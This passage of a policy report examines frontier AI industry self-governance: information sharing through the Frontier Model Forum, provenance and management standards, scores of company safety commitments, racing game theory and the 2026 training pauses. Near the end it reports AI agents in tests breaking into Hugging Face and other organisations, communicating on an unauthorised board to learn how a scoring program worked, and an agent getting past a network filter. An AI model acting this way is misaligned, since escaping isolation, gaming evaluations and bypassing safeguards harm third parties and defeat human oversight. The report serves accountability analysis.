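The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including model evaluations, better safeguards and safety research. Microsoft could therefore train its models to refuse the prompt or add it to its own tests, but it could not use a warning about a rival's new capability to design a competing product. That limit is hard to enforce, because managers who know that a competitor's agent can work alone for days cannot easily forget it when they plan their own.

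The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement at first covered only its members, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum has since said it wants to try sharing with other frontier developers and to open channels to governments. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders do not know whether or how the Forum enforces it.

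The Forum also argues that sharing a finding should not trigger a legal duty to report it to a regulator, because such a duty would make companies share less. That is probably true, but without the duty, five competitors could learn of a dangerous flaw before any government does.

### Did companies use the agreement in 2026?

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared details of security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions in biology and cybersecurity that have both harmless and dangerous uses. It gave no figures, so it is unclear how often members shared information.

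The best-documented case of cooperation through the Forum is partly commercial. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than building the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

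Distillation is a real safety concern. Meserole told Congress that it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that if the copy's maker releases it openly, anyone can misuse it. But US officials estimated that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, so the companies had good reason to cooperate even if they did not care about safety.

There seems to be no public evidence that OpenAI used the agreement when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The agreement was not designed for emergencies. The Forum distinguishes sharing, which is continuous and voluntary, from reporting an incident to the authorities and from containing it. Hugging Face was not a member, so a warning sent only to members would not have reached it. Sharing could still have been useful afterwards, because other developers needed to know how the agents got out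 of their test environment. The public cannot see whether OpenAI told them through the Forum.

### C2PA and the origin of media

C2PA's standard deals with forged and AI-generated media. A camera that follows the standard computes a short code from the image data, signs the code with a secret key and stores the result in the file. A newspaper's software can later recompute the code, and the two codes won't match if someone has altered the picture without recording the change. Editing programs can add their own signed entries, and an image generator can record that it made the picture.

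Sony has its most direct influence in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), because it makes cameras that can attach a record of origin to the images they capture. It sits on the steering committee with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and in 2025 it extended these records to video with a professional camcorder, the PXW-Z300. Microsoft helped found C2PA after working with the BBC on an earlier project to trace the origin of news, and it attaches the records to images made with its AI tools.

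In 2025 C2PA also began a programme to check whether products follow the standard. The need for such checks became clear in September, when Nikon cancelled the certificates for its own signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that it had not authentically captured. A valid signature is useful evidence of where a picture came from, but a screenshot removes the record even when the camera works properly, so a missing signature proves very little.

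### ISO/IEC 42001 and company management

SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organisation, in December 2023. A company that follows it sets a policy, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and effects on people, audits its own work and corrects the problems it finds. An outside firm can then certify that the company does these things. In July 2025 the committee added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the certifying firms, making it harder for a company to choose a lenient one.

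Microsoft has obtained certificates for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot. These give customers some assurance about how Microsoft manages the products, but the standard has no threshold for dangerous abilities, so a developer could accept a severe risk and keep its certificate. The standard would suit Sony, which already assesses AI within the quality system for its electronics. Sony would benefit mostly from having an outsider check those assessments.

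### From an industry report to company rules and law

Companies can influence the law by first agreeing among themselves on good practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) shows how this works, although the law also influences what companies agree on.

In June 2025 the Forum compared the existing safety frameworks of its six members. It found growing agreement on three fields: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. It also described two kinds of threshold. A model crosses the first when it gains an ability that could enable extreme harm. The developer then applies the second to decide whether its safeguards make further training or release acceptable.

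Microsoft's framework already covered those three fields in February 2025, so the Forum was partly describing Microsoft's existing rules. In 2026 Microsoft added two more, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Both are among the four risks named in the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which suggests that regulators influenced this change more than the Forum did.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework and explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Forum's report, in which six leading developers describe their shared practice, is an obvious candidate for the last of these, which would give it a role in legal compliance. However, the Act covers smaller economic losses than the Forum describes. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1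 billion in damage, or at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, while the Forum says these frameworks address economic damage on the scale of tens of billions of dollars.

Companies can also work together through formal standards. INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards, has a project on managing the unique risks of frontier AI, which Meserole cites as part of the effort to standardise company frameworks. Its finished work could become one of the national standards that California expects developers to consider.

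Weaknesses can spread the same way. The Forum warns of "risk creep" when companies count only the danger that a new model adds to existing tools, as Microsoft may do. Suppose a model needs extra safeguards if it raises an unskilled attacker's chance of success by ten percentage points. Five openly released models that each add four points would together raise it by 20 points, but none would need the extra safeguards. At the time of the report, Anthropic avoided this in its first assessments by comparing every model with what was possible in 2023. The Forum did not settle the disagreement. If a national standard adopted the looser method, a company could comply while the total danger kept growing.

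### Who pays, and who steers?

Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It had found no sign that membership changed how companies behaved or led them to consult campaigners regularly, and it thought the role of groups like itself was shrinking. It also wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance. Equal board seats could not settle this complaint, because the directors govern the Partnership and have no power over the companies' products.

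The criticism applies more strongly to the Forum, where companies provide all the money and board members. They can choose to work on preventing the copying of their models, which costs them sales, and leave aside a proposal that would cost them more. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but its technical reports can still affect what legislators regard as normal.

The usual reply, that only developers have the necessary knowledge, is convincing for an unreleased model or a new jailbreak, since outsiders may not know that either exists. It is much less convincing on how much danger the public should accept, a question that the Frontier Model Forum itself says requires "inclusive public discourse". Developers have also never been the only experts, and outsiders can learn a great deal when companies give them access. METR, an independent research organisation, published an early guide to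 safety frameworks in 2023, and government institutes now test Microsoft's models.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon form a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They then reportedly planned to launch the body themselves by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The White House accord lacks common standards for its auditors, so the new body could fill that gap, but the companies would then help decide who is qualified to audit them.

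## Do companies keep their commitments?

Companies have kept some of their AI safety commitments and missed others, and outsiders often cannot tell which. By the end of 2024, the 16 companies that had joined the White House commitments of 2023 could show, on average, that they had done about half of what they promised. Of the 20 companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, 12 had one by December 2025. Microsoft scored well above average on the White House commitments and published its framework on time. Sony did not join either set of commitments.

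### How researchers scored the White House commitments

The fullest study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each quoting the White House text. For each indicator, a company earned one point if it had published enough to show that it had done what the text describes, and zero otherwise. The researchers counted only what companies had released about themselves by 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports.

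One indicator covers external red-teaming, for which the White House text requires a company to draw on "independent domain experts". Microsoft scored zero because it had written that it was building capacity for outside testing but did not make clear whether outside experts had tested its models. Nvidia got the point for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, where outsiders attacked several companies' models. A single event is weak evidence of regular testing, and Microsoft may have lost its point because of a vague sentence in a report.

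Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers judged the company's flagship, a choice supported by the text of the commitments. The July 2023 wording covered models more powerful than the industry's frontier, but Wang and colleagues point out that the White House changed this when eight more companies joined in September. The new wording covers models more powerful than the company's own best, so it also applies to companies that trail the industry's leaders.

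Two researchers scored every indicator separately, and the whole group settled their disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The group attributes much of the disagreement to the commitments, which are often vague. For example, companies promised to work on "protecting children" without specifying what that would involve.

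### The results

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%). Anthropic had 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22 (73%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%). The average was 52% in the longer version of the paper. The shorter version, which Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings, gives 53.3% in the text and 54% in the abstract. One passage of the longer version gives Microsoft's score as 83%, but its tables and the text of the shorter version both give 73%.

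| Commitment | Indicators | Average | Microsoft | Apple | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Watermarks and records of origin | 4 | 92% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 71% | 14% | 86% |
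| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Help with large social problems | 3 | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| All indicators | 30 | 52% | 73% | 13% | 53% |

Much of Microsoft's evidence came from its own small model, Phi-4, rather than from the more capable OpenAI models it sold through Azure. Microsoft lost points because its published testing methods did not cover a model's ability to act alone or copy itself, and its safety results for Phi-4 did not cover CBRN weapons. It also lost the point for sharing information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Microsoft's testing agreements with American and British institutes in May 2026 would probably earn it that point today, and perhaps the one for external red-teaming as well. It would then have 24 points, or 80%.

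Apple had less time than the others, since it joined in July 2024, five months before the cut-off. It got four points, for joining a US government consortium on AI safety, for reporting what its models could do, and for safety research and privacy. It got no point for red-teaming, because it had described its internal process without naming the risks it tested for, and none for safety evaluations, although it had published some results. A more generous scorer could have given Apple six points, but it would still have come last.

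Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. Eleven scored zero, including Apple, IBM, Meta and Nvidia, and no company earned all three points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

The average for the commitment to secure model weights depends on how the software company Palantir is scored. The researchers did not know of any frontier model that Palantir had developed. They give it zero in their main tables but full marks by default in the appendix, because a company with no such weights has nothing to protect. The average is 16.7% if Palantir gets zero and 22.9% if it gets full marks. The conference version uses 22.9% in its text, but 17% remains in its abstract. The problem arose because the White House gave every company the same duties. Its 2024 commitments on sexual images made without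 consent avoided this by giving Meta and Microsoft different tasks, since they run different kinds of service.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest, averaging 74% against 39% for the other ten companies. Membership could earn a company two of the rubric's 30 points, for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a forum that discusses risks. Those two add only about seven percentage points to a score, so most of the gap must have other causes. The members also train most of the leading models and have larger safety teams to write about.

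### What such a score measures

These scores measure disclosure. Companies promised to publish reports on their models, but not proof that they had kept their other commitments. A company that guarded its weights carefully without disclosing how could score zero.

That excuse is fairly good for the security of model weights, because a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company had met it by describing its practices in general terms, so the others could probably have published something without much risk. The excuse is very weak for rewards to outsiders who report flaws, because a reward only works if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero there too.

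A high score can also overstate how well a company kept a commitment. The average score for watermarks was 92%, but companies whose models produce no sound or images got full marks automatically. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Among the companies that make such models, the average was 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

The researchers also gave a company credit for a helpful step even if another of its actions worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with organisations that fight child abuse, although its encrypted messaging makes such abuse harder to detect. Similarly, if a company published an excellent security policy but its engineers ignored it, someone relying on public documents would not know.

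The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 42.5%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. This supports the objection that leading companies promised what they were already doing. Testing that objection properly would have required scoring the same companies before they signed. As an easier remedy for future pledges, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company report after six months what it has done about each promise.

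### How much the weighting matters

Because every indicator counts equally, commitments with more indicators have more influence on the total. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for finding flaws have two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. That ratio comes from how many separate phrases the researchers found in each commitment, and nothing in the White House text supports it.

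IBM shows how much difference this can make. It earned 16 of the 30 points, or 53%, which puts it slightly above average. If each of the eight commitments counts equally instead, its score is the average of its eight results:

(0 + 50 + 0 + 0 + 100 + 86 + 50 + 67) ÷ 8 ≈ 44%

IBM's score falls by nine percentage points because 10 of its 16 points came from public reporting and watermarks. Microsoft's score rises only from 73% to 74% because its results are more even. Google's score falls from 77% to 72%, putting it behind Microsoft.

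Someone mainly worried about severe risk might count only red-teaming, information sharing and the security of model weights, which together have ten indicators. OpenAI and Anthropic would then score 90%, Microsoft 60%, IBM 20% and Apple 10%. Microsoft's lead over IBM would double, from 20 percentage points to 40. The order of the top four companies means little, because only one or two points separate neighbours and a different weighting can reverse them. OpenAI would remain far ahead of Apple under any reasonable weighting.

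### Who published a safety framework?

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it required a particular document by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compares the 12 frameworks METR had found and records what each contains. The table combines these findings with METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which also covers companies without a framework.

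| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Framework that lacks at least one of these | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Partial document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework found | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

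Sixty per cent of the signatories had published a framework, but only 30% had one with all three of these elements, which are part of the Seoul commitments. Amazon and xAI had no conditions for halting development. Naver and Nvidia had no capability thresholds, and Cohere had none of the three elements. Cohere's framework deals with harms such as malware and illegal discrimination, which are mostly not the severe risks that the pledge was about.

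It is harder to establish whether a company published its framework late than whether it published one at all. An earlier version of METR's index includes Microsoft's framework of February 2025 but lists Nvidia among the companies without one. Nvidia must therefore have published in the last few days before the summit or missed the deadline. The same version lists xAI's framework as a draft. A draft arguably meets a commitment to publish, but a company can disown it more easily than a final one.

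IBM and Samsung only partly kept their commitments. IBM summarised its existing AI governance but did not set out how it would manage severe risks, while Samsung wrote only about AI on consumer devices. Both companies could argue that they train few models that need a fuller framework. That is a fair argument for a short framework, but not for leaving out the parts they had promised.

METR also had to decide what counts as a framework. Inflection published a page called *Our policy on frontier safety* in 2023, before the Seoul summit, but METR lists the company as having no framework. METR's comparison shows only whether a framework contains an element, so a vague threshold counts the same as a precise one, and a company gets the same entry whether or not it follows its rules.

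By the summer of 2026, the position had improved in some places and worsened in others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Sixteen months after their frameworks were due, Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none, and the index's reviewers were still urging Mistral to publish a full one. The index does not cover the other four companies in the bottom row, so their later position is less clear.

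The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their promises to pause. These are four of the six companies in the top row, so a count of complete frameworks would probably be lower now than in December 2025. Microsoft, by contrast, kept its pause clause.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns for action against catastrophic risks from AI. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six fields, guided by 37 indicators that they could weigh as they saw fit. The institute published the average grades but kept each expert's grades confidential.

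No company scored above a C+ in the 2026 AI Safety Index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where 4 is an A and 2 is a C. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, although Google DeepMind only just did and OpenAI narrowly missed the 2.3 needed for a C+. Meta came fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

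The grades of the top four companies, from the Future of Life Institute's summary, vary a lot by field.

| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

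"Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's. Every company did badly in this category, including those that publish a lot about their work. The experts gave some credit for research on reading a model's internal workings and its written reasoning, but objected that detecting a dangerous intention does not prevent a model from acting on it.

Some of their criticisms concern who can stop a release. They could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement. At OpenAI, leadership can overrule the group that advises on safety. They also found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblower protection policy but had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. Weaknesses like these could undermine the internal teams that the White House accord requires.

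Google and Meta are the only large American technology groups in the index. The institute did not grade Microsoft, Amazon, Apple or Sony. The most detailed outside score of Microsoft's public promises is therefore still the one from Wang and colleagues, which uses only evidence from before Microsoft published its framework.

The index's experts graded companies against their own idea of adequate safety, not against the companies' promises, so a company could get a bad grade without breaking a commitment. DeepSeek failed, but it never signed the Seoul commitments and so had no duty under them to publish a framework. Google scored 77% in the study by Wang and colleagues and a C in the index. Both results can be right, because Google had published evidence for most of what it promised in 2023, but the experts thought this kind of work was far from enough to address the danger.

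### Objections to the grades

Readers who think the danger is smaller will find the grades too harsh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. A panel with more varied views might have given higher grades for existential safety. Publishing the individual grades, even without names, would show whether the experts agreed.

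The survey may also have affected the results. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, and three of those four failed. Companies that answered could fill gaps in the public evidence, such as on outside testing, while the experts had to judge the others on what they had published. Not answering is a fair reason to trust a company less, but it makes it hard to tell whether the company is careless or just secretive. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies showed little interest in taking part at first but that more than half now do.

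Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and use its models, and can add the safety controls their situation requires. It also argued that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else, and that open models are a check on that power.

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators, since an open developer will look worse on any measure of how it monitors use. But that does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul. Releasing weights openly does not prevent a company from writing down its thresholds, and Meta, which has also released open models, published a framework. If anything, an open developer needs thresholds more, because it cannot take back a model after release.

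### The Bing test in India

Microsoft's most serious reported lapse predates the public pledges. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review advanced models. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a New Yorker investigation found that Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

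Microsoft has described the board more favourably. In a 2023 account of its safety work, it wrote that the two companies had used the review process for several frontier models, including GPT-4. This is consistent with the report, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the wider launch. But Microsoft also wrote in that account that the companies review models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". It could argue that a limited trial is not a release, but that argument is weak if members of the public were using the model without knowing it.

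In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that it wanted to escape from the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seem to have come across the chatbot months earlier. A review before the Indian test would have given Microsoft an earlier chance to find such behaviour.

If the report is right, Microsoft bypassed an arrangement with its partner rather than breaking a promise to a government. The case is still relevant to the later pledges, which rely heavily on internal reviews. A review board protects the public only if staff cannot launch a product without its approval, and outsiders seldom find out when staff bypass the board. In this case, the public learned of the reported bypass from reporters, years after the test.

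### When companies declare their own success

Outside researchers have also disputed companies' claims to have kept their commitments. Meta counted its public reports on its models' abilities and limits as proof that it shared information about risks. Wang and colleagues rejected this because public reporting is a separate commitment in the White House text. They required companies to share information that wasn't public, such as a private warning to competitors about a new way around safeguards. Meta still earned its points for information sharing, through the Frontier Model Forum and a government consortium.

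Salesforce, which sells business software, cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. The researchers gave it no point because it had not made clear that the programme covered its AI systems. The fault may lie in Salesforce's wording rather than in its programme, and one more sentence could have clarified whether AI systems were covered.

In both cases, the researchers could reach a conclusion only because the company had tied its claim to a particular commitment. Few companies do this in detail. Wang and colleagues single out Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the steps it has taken. Anthropic wrote the page itself, so it does not prove compliance, but its claims are specific enough for critics to check.

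## Why is restraint hard to keep when companies compete?

Restraint is hard to keep because a company that slows down alone bears all the losses from doing so, and rivals can take its customers, while everyone benefits from the added safety. Companies can still hold back together if each expects the others to notice a breach quickly and respond. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all delayed some of their work for safety reasons, usually after something had gone wrong, but each acted alone and competitors kept releasing models.

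### A game between two companies

In a hypothetical case, two equally strong AI companies can each either race or restrain themselves by holding back a model until its safeguards work. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the first company's number before the second's.

| | Second company restrains itself | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| First company restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
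| First company races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second company holds back, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the second company races, the first gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the second company. So both race and get 1 each, though both would have got 3 by holding back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even a company that cares a lot about safety does worst if it holds back and its rival does not, so the dilemma can arise without careless managers.

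A shareholder with equal stakes in both companies would want both to hold back, because the two payoffs then total 6, compared with 4 if one company races and 2 if both do. Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but its stake in OpenAI is far larger.

### Why checks have to be fast

Companies release models repeatedly, so a breach today can hurt them later. Suppose each company restrains itself until the other races, then races in every later round. Let *w* be the weight a company puts on the next round. If *w* is 0.5, a point in the next round counts for half as much as a point now. The weight is low if managers are impatient or doubt there will be a next round.

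A company that keeps to the arrangement gets 3 in every round:

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − w)

A company that breaks it gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round:

4 + w + w² + … = 4 + w ÷ (1 − w)

A company does at least as well by showing restraint if 3 ≥ 4(1 − w) + w, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/3. Even fairly impatient companies could meet that condition.

If the rival needs two rounds to notice, the racer collects 4 twice before the punishment starts. The condition becomes w² ≥ 1/3, so the weight has to reach about 0.58. With a weight of 0.5, restraint is worth 6 in total, while a breach is worth 5 if the rival notices after one round and 6.5 if it takes two. The same two companies would therefore keep their arrangement in the first case and break it in the second. If a breach goes unseen for four rounds, the weight has to be about 0.76.

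Training a model is harder for competitors to notice than releasing one. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A competitor without inside access could only have guessed that these models existed.

The punishment in this game is also dangerous, because both companies race. If the injured company forgives its rival after a few rounds, the public is safer afterwards, but the threat deters less. The companies then need to put more weight on the future for restraint to last.

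### More companies, outsiders and a decisive lead

An arrangement has more ways to fail when more companies are involved. If each of six companies has a 95% chance of keeping its word in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all six do is about 74%. Under the same assumptions, the chance for all twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments would be about 36%.

Companies that never joined an agreement, such as DeepSeek, can win customers while the others hold back, and the others cannot deter them by threatening to end it. If this reduces the reward for joint restraint from 3 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the weight that companies must place on future payoffs to sustain restraint doubles from 1/3 to 2/3.

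A decisive lead makes restraint even harder, because it could remove the punishment altogether. Suppose a company that races alone has a probability *p* of getting so far ahead that its rival can never catch up, and then collects 4 in every round. Restraint then requires w(1 − p) ≥ 1/3. If p is 1/2, w must be at least 2/3. If p is 2/3 or more, no company that discounts the future at all will hold back.

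AI that speeds up AI research could make such a lead more likely. METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers still direct the work. If AI systems began to design their successors without people, a process called full recursive self-improvement, a lead of a few months might be worth much more than it is now.

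### What the theory of racing adds

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied an AI race with a single winner. In their model, each team's speed is its skill minus the level of safety it chooses. The fastest team wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The researchers found that adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

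"Racing to the Precipice", which models teams competing to build AI, surprisingly finds that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. A leader that knows its lead is narrow can take only a few precautions before it loses.

This is compatible with the case for fast checks, because the two arguments are about different information. Competitors need to know whether a company has kept its promise, but not how far ahead it is, since knowing that might make them hurry. A good inspector would therefore publish whether the promise was kept without revealing the company's lead, which is difficult when the promise concerns the speed of progress.

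Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They named five things that make cooperation more likely. One is greater trust that others will cooperate. The other four correspond to the payoffs in the table: a higher reward for joint restraint, a smaller loss for a company that holds back alone, a smaller gain for a lone racer, and a worse result when everyone races. Governments and companies can change some of these. For instance, a fine of 2 points on a lone racer would reduce its payoff from 4 to 2 and make restraint the better choice when its rival also holds back.

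### Does safety sell?

Markets might impose such a fine without government action. A bank will hesitate to buy an agent that has broken into other companies' systems, an insurer can charge its developer more, and investors can sell their shares. If the expected penalty for racing is more than 1 point, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, because the payoff from racing drops from 4 to less than restraint's 3 if the rival holds back, and from 1 to less than restraint's 0 if the rival races.

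Employees can apply similar pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

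Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting method but doubts that the trade-off is worthwhile. He argues that if even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate, getting others to copy them does too little good to justify making everyone go faster, particularly since a company in second place can also set an example.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the break-in at Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But less than four months after Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, investors valued it at around $1.5 trillion. They may have reasonably judged that those breaches did little damage.

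Market pressure should promote safety best when a failure hurts the customers who paid for the product and they can tell which supplier is safer. It is weaker at preventing rare disasters that mainly hurt other people. A developer cannot pay out more than it owns, so the victims or the state would bear part of a very large loss. Insurers also have no record of past AI disasters on which to base premiums.

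Large customers can also encourage or discourage restraint. Because Sony uses models from many suppliers, it could quickly drop an unsafe developer, but also a careful one whose new model is late.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It then removed the promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research.

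In terms of the game, Anthropic was refusing to accept the payoff of 0. That is understandable, but its new condition may rarely be met. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of general capability and was three points behind on another, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. On those measures neither company had a significant lead. If every developer adopted Anthropic's rule, all of them would be free to continue in a close race, which is when they are most tempted to skip precautions.

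The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, regardless of who is ahead. OpenAI argues that such a release raises the danger to the world anyway, so its own safeguards achieve less. It promises to confirm first that the risk has changed, then to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

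OpenAI's provision is closer to the strategy that sustains restraint in the repeated game, and outsiders can see whether a rival has released something. However, a single reckless company could lead OpenAI to loosen its rules, and another company could then use that as an excuse to loosen its own. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the provision may change.

Microsoft's pause clause makes no exception for competitors. Its stated purpose, to give safeguards time to catch up with a risk, applies however fast others are moving. Microsoft can also keep the promise more easily than Anthropic can, because if it paused its own models, it would still earn money from hosting OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Rivals can still affect whether the clause applies, because Microsoft may consider existing tools when it judges how much risk a new model adds.

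### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes its first pauses in reinforcement learning, which resulted from the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from each other, but METR's investigation in August found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

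Anthropic's breaches also happened during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had misconfigured the tests and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic described its response a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes a much wider pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported OpenAI's decision not to release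 GPT-6.1 Astra.

Meta's delay is the least documented. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned it in September while arguing about whether the industry needed to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

| Company and action | Trigger | Length | What rivals did around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August |
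| Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training environments | Breaches of three organisations | Several weeks | OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Meta delayed a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
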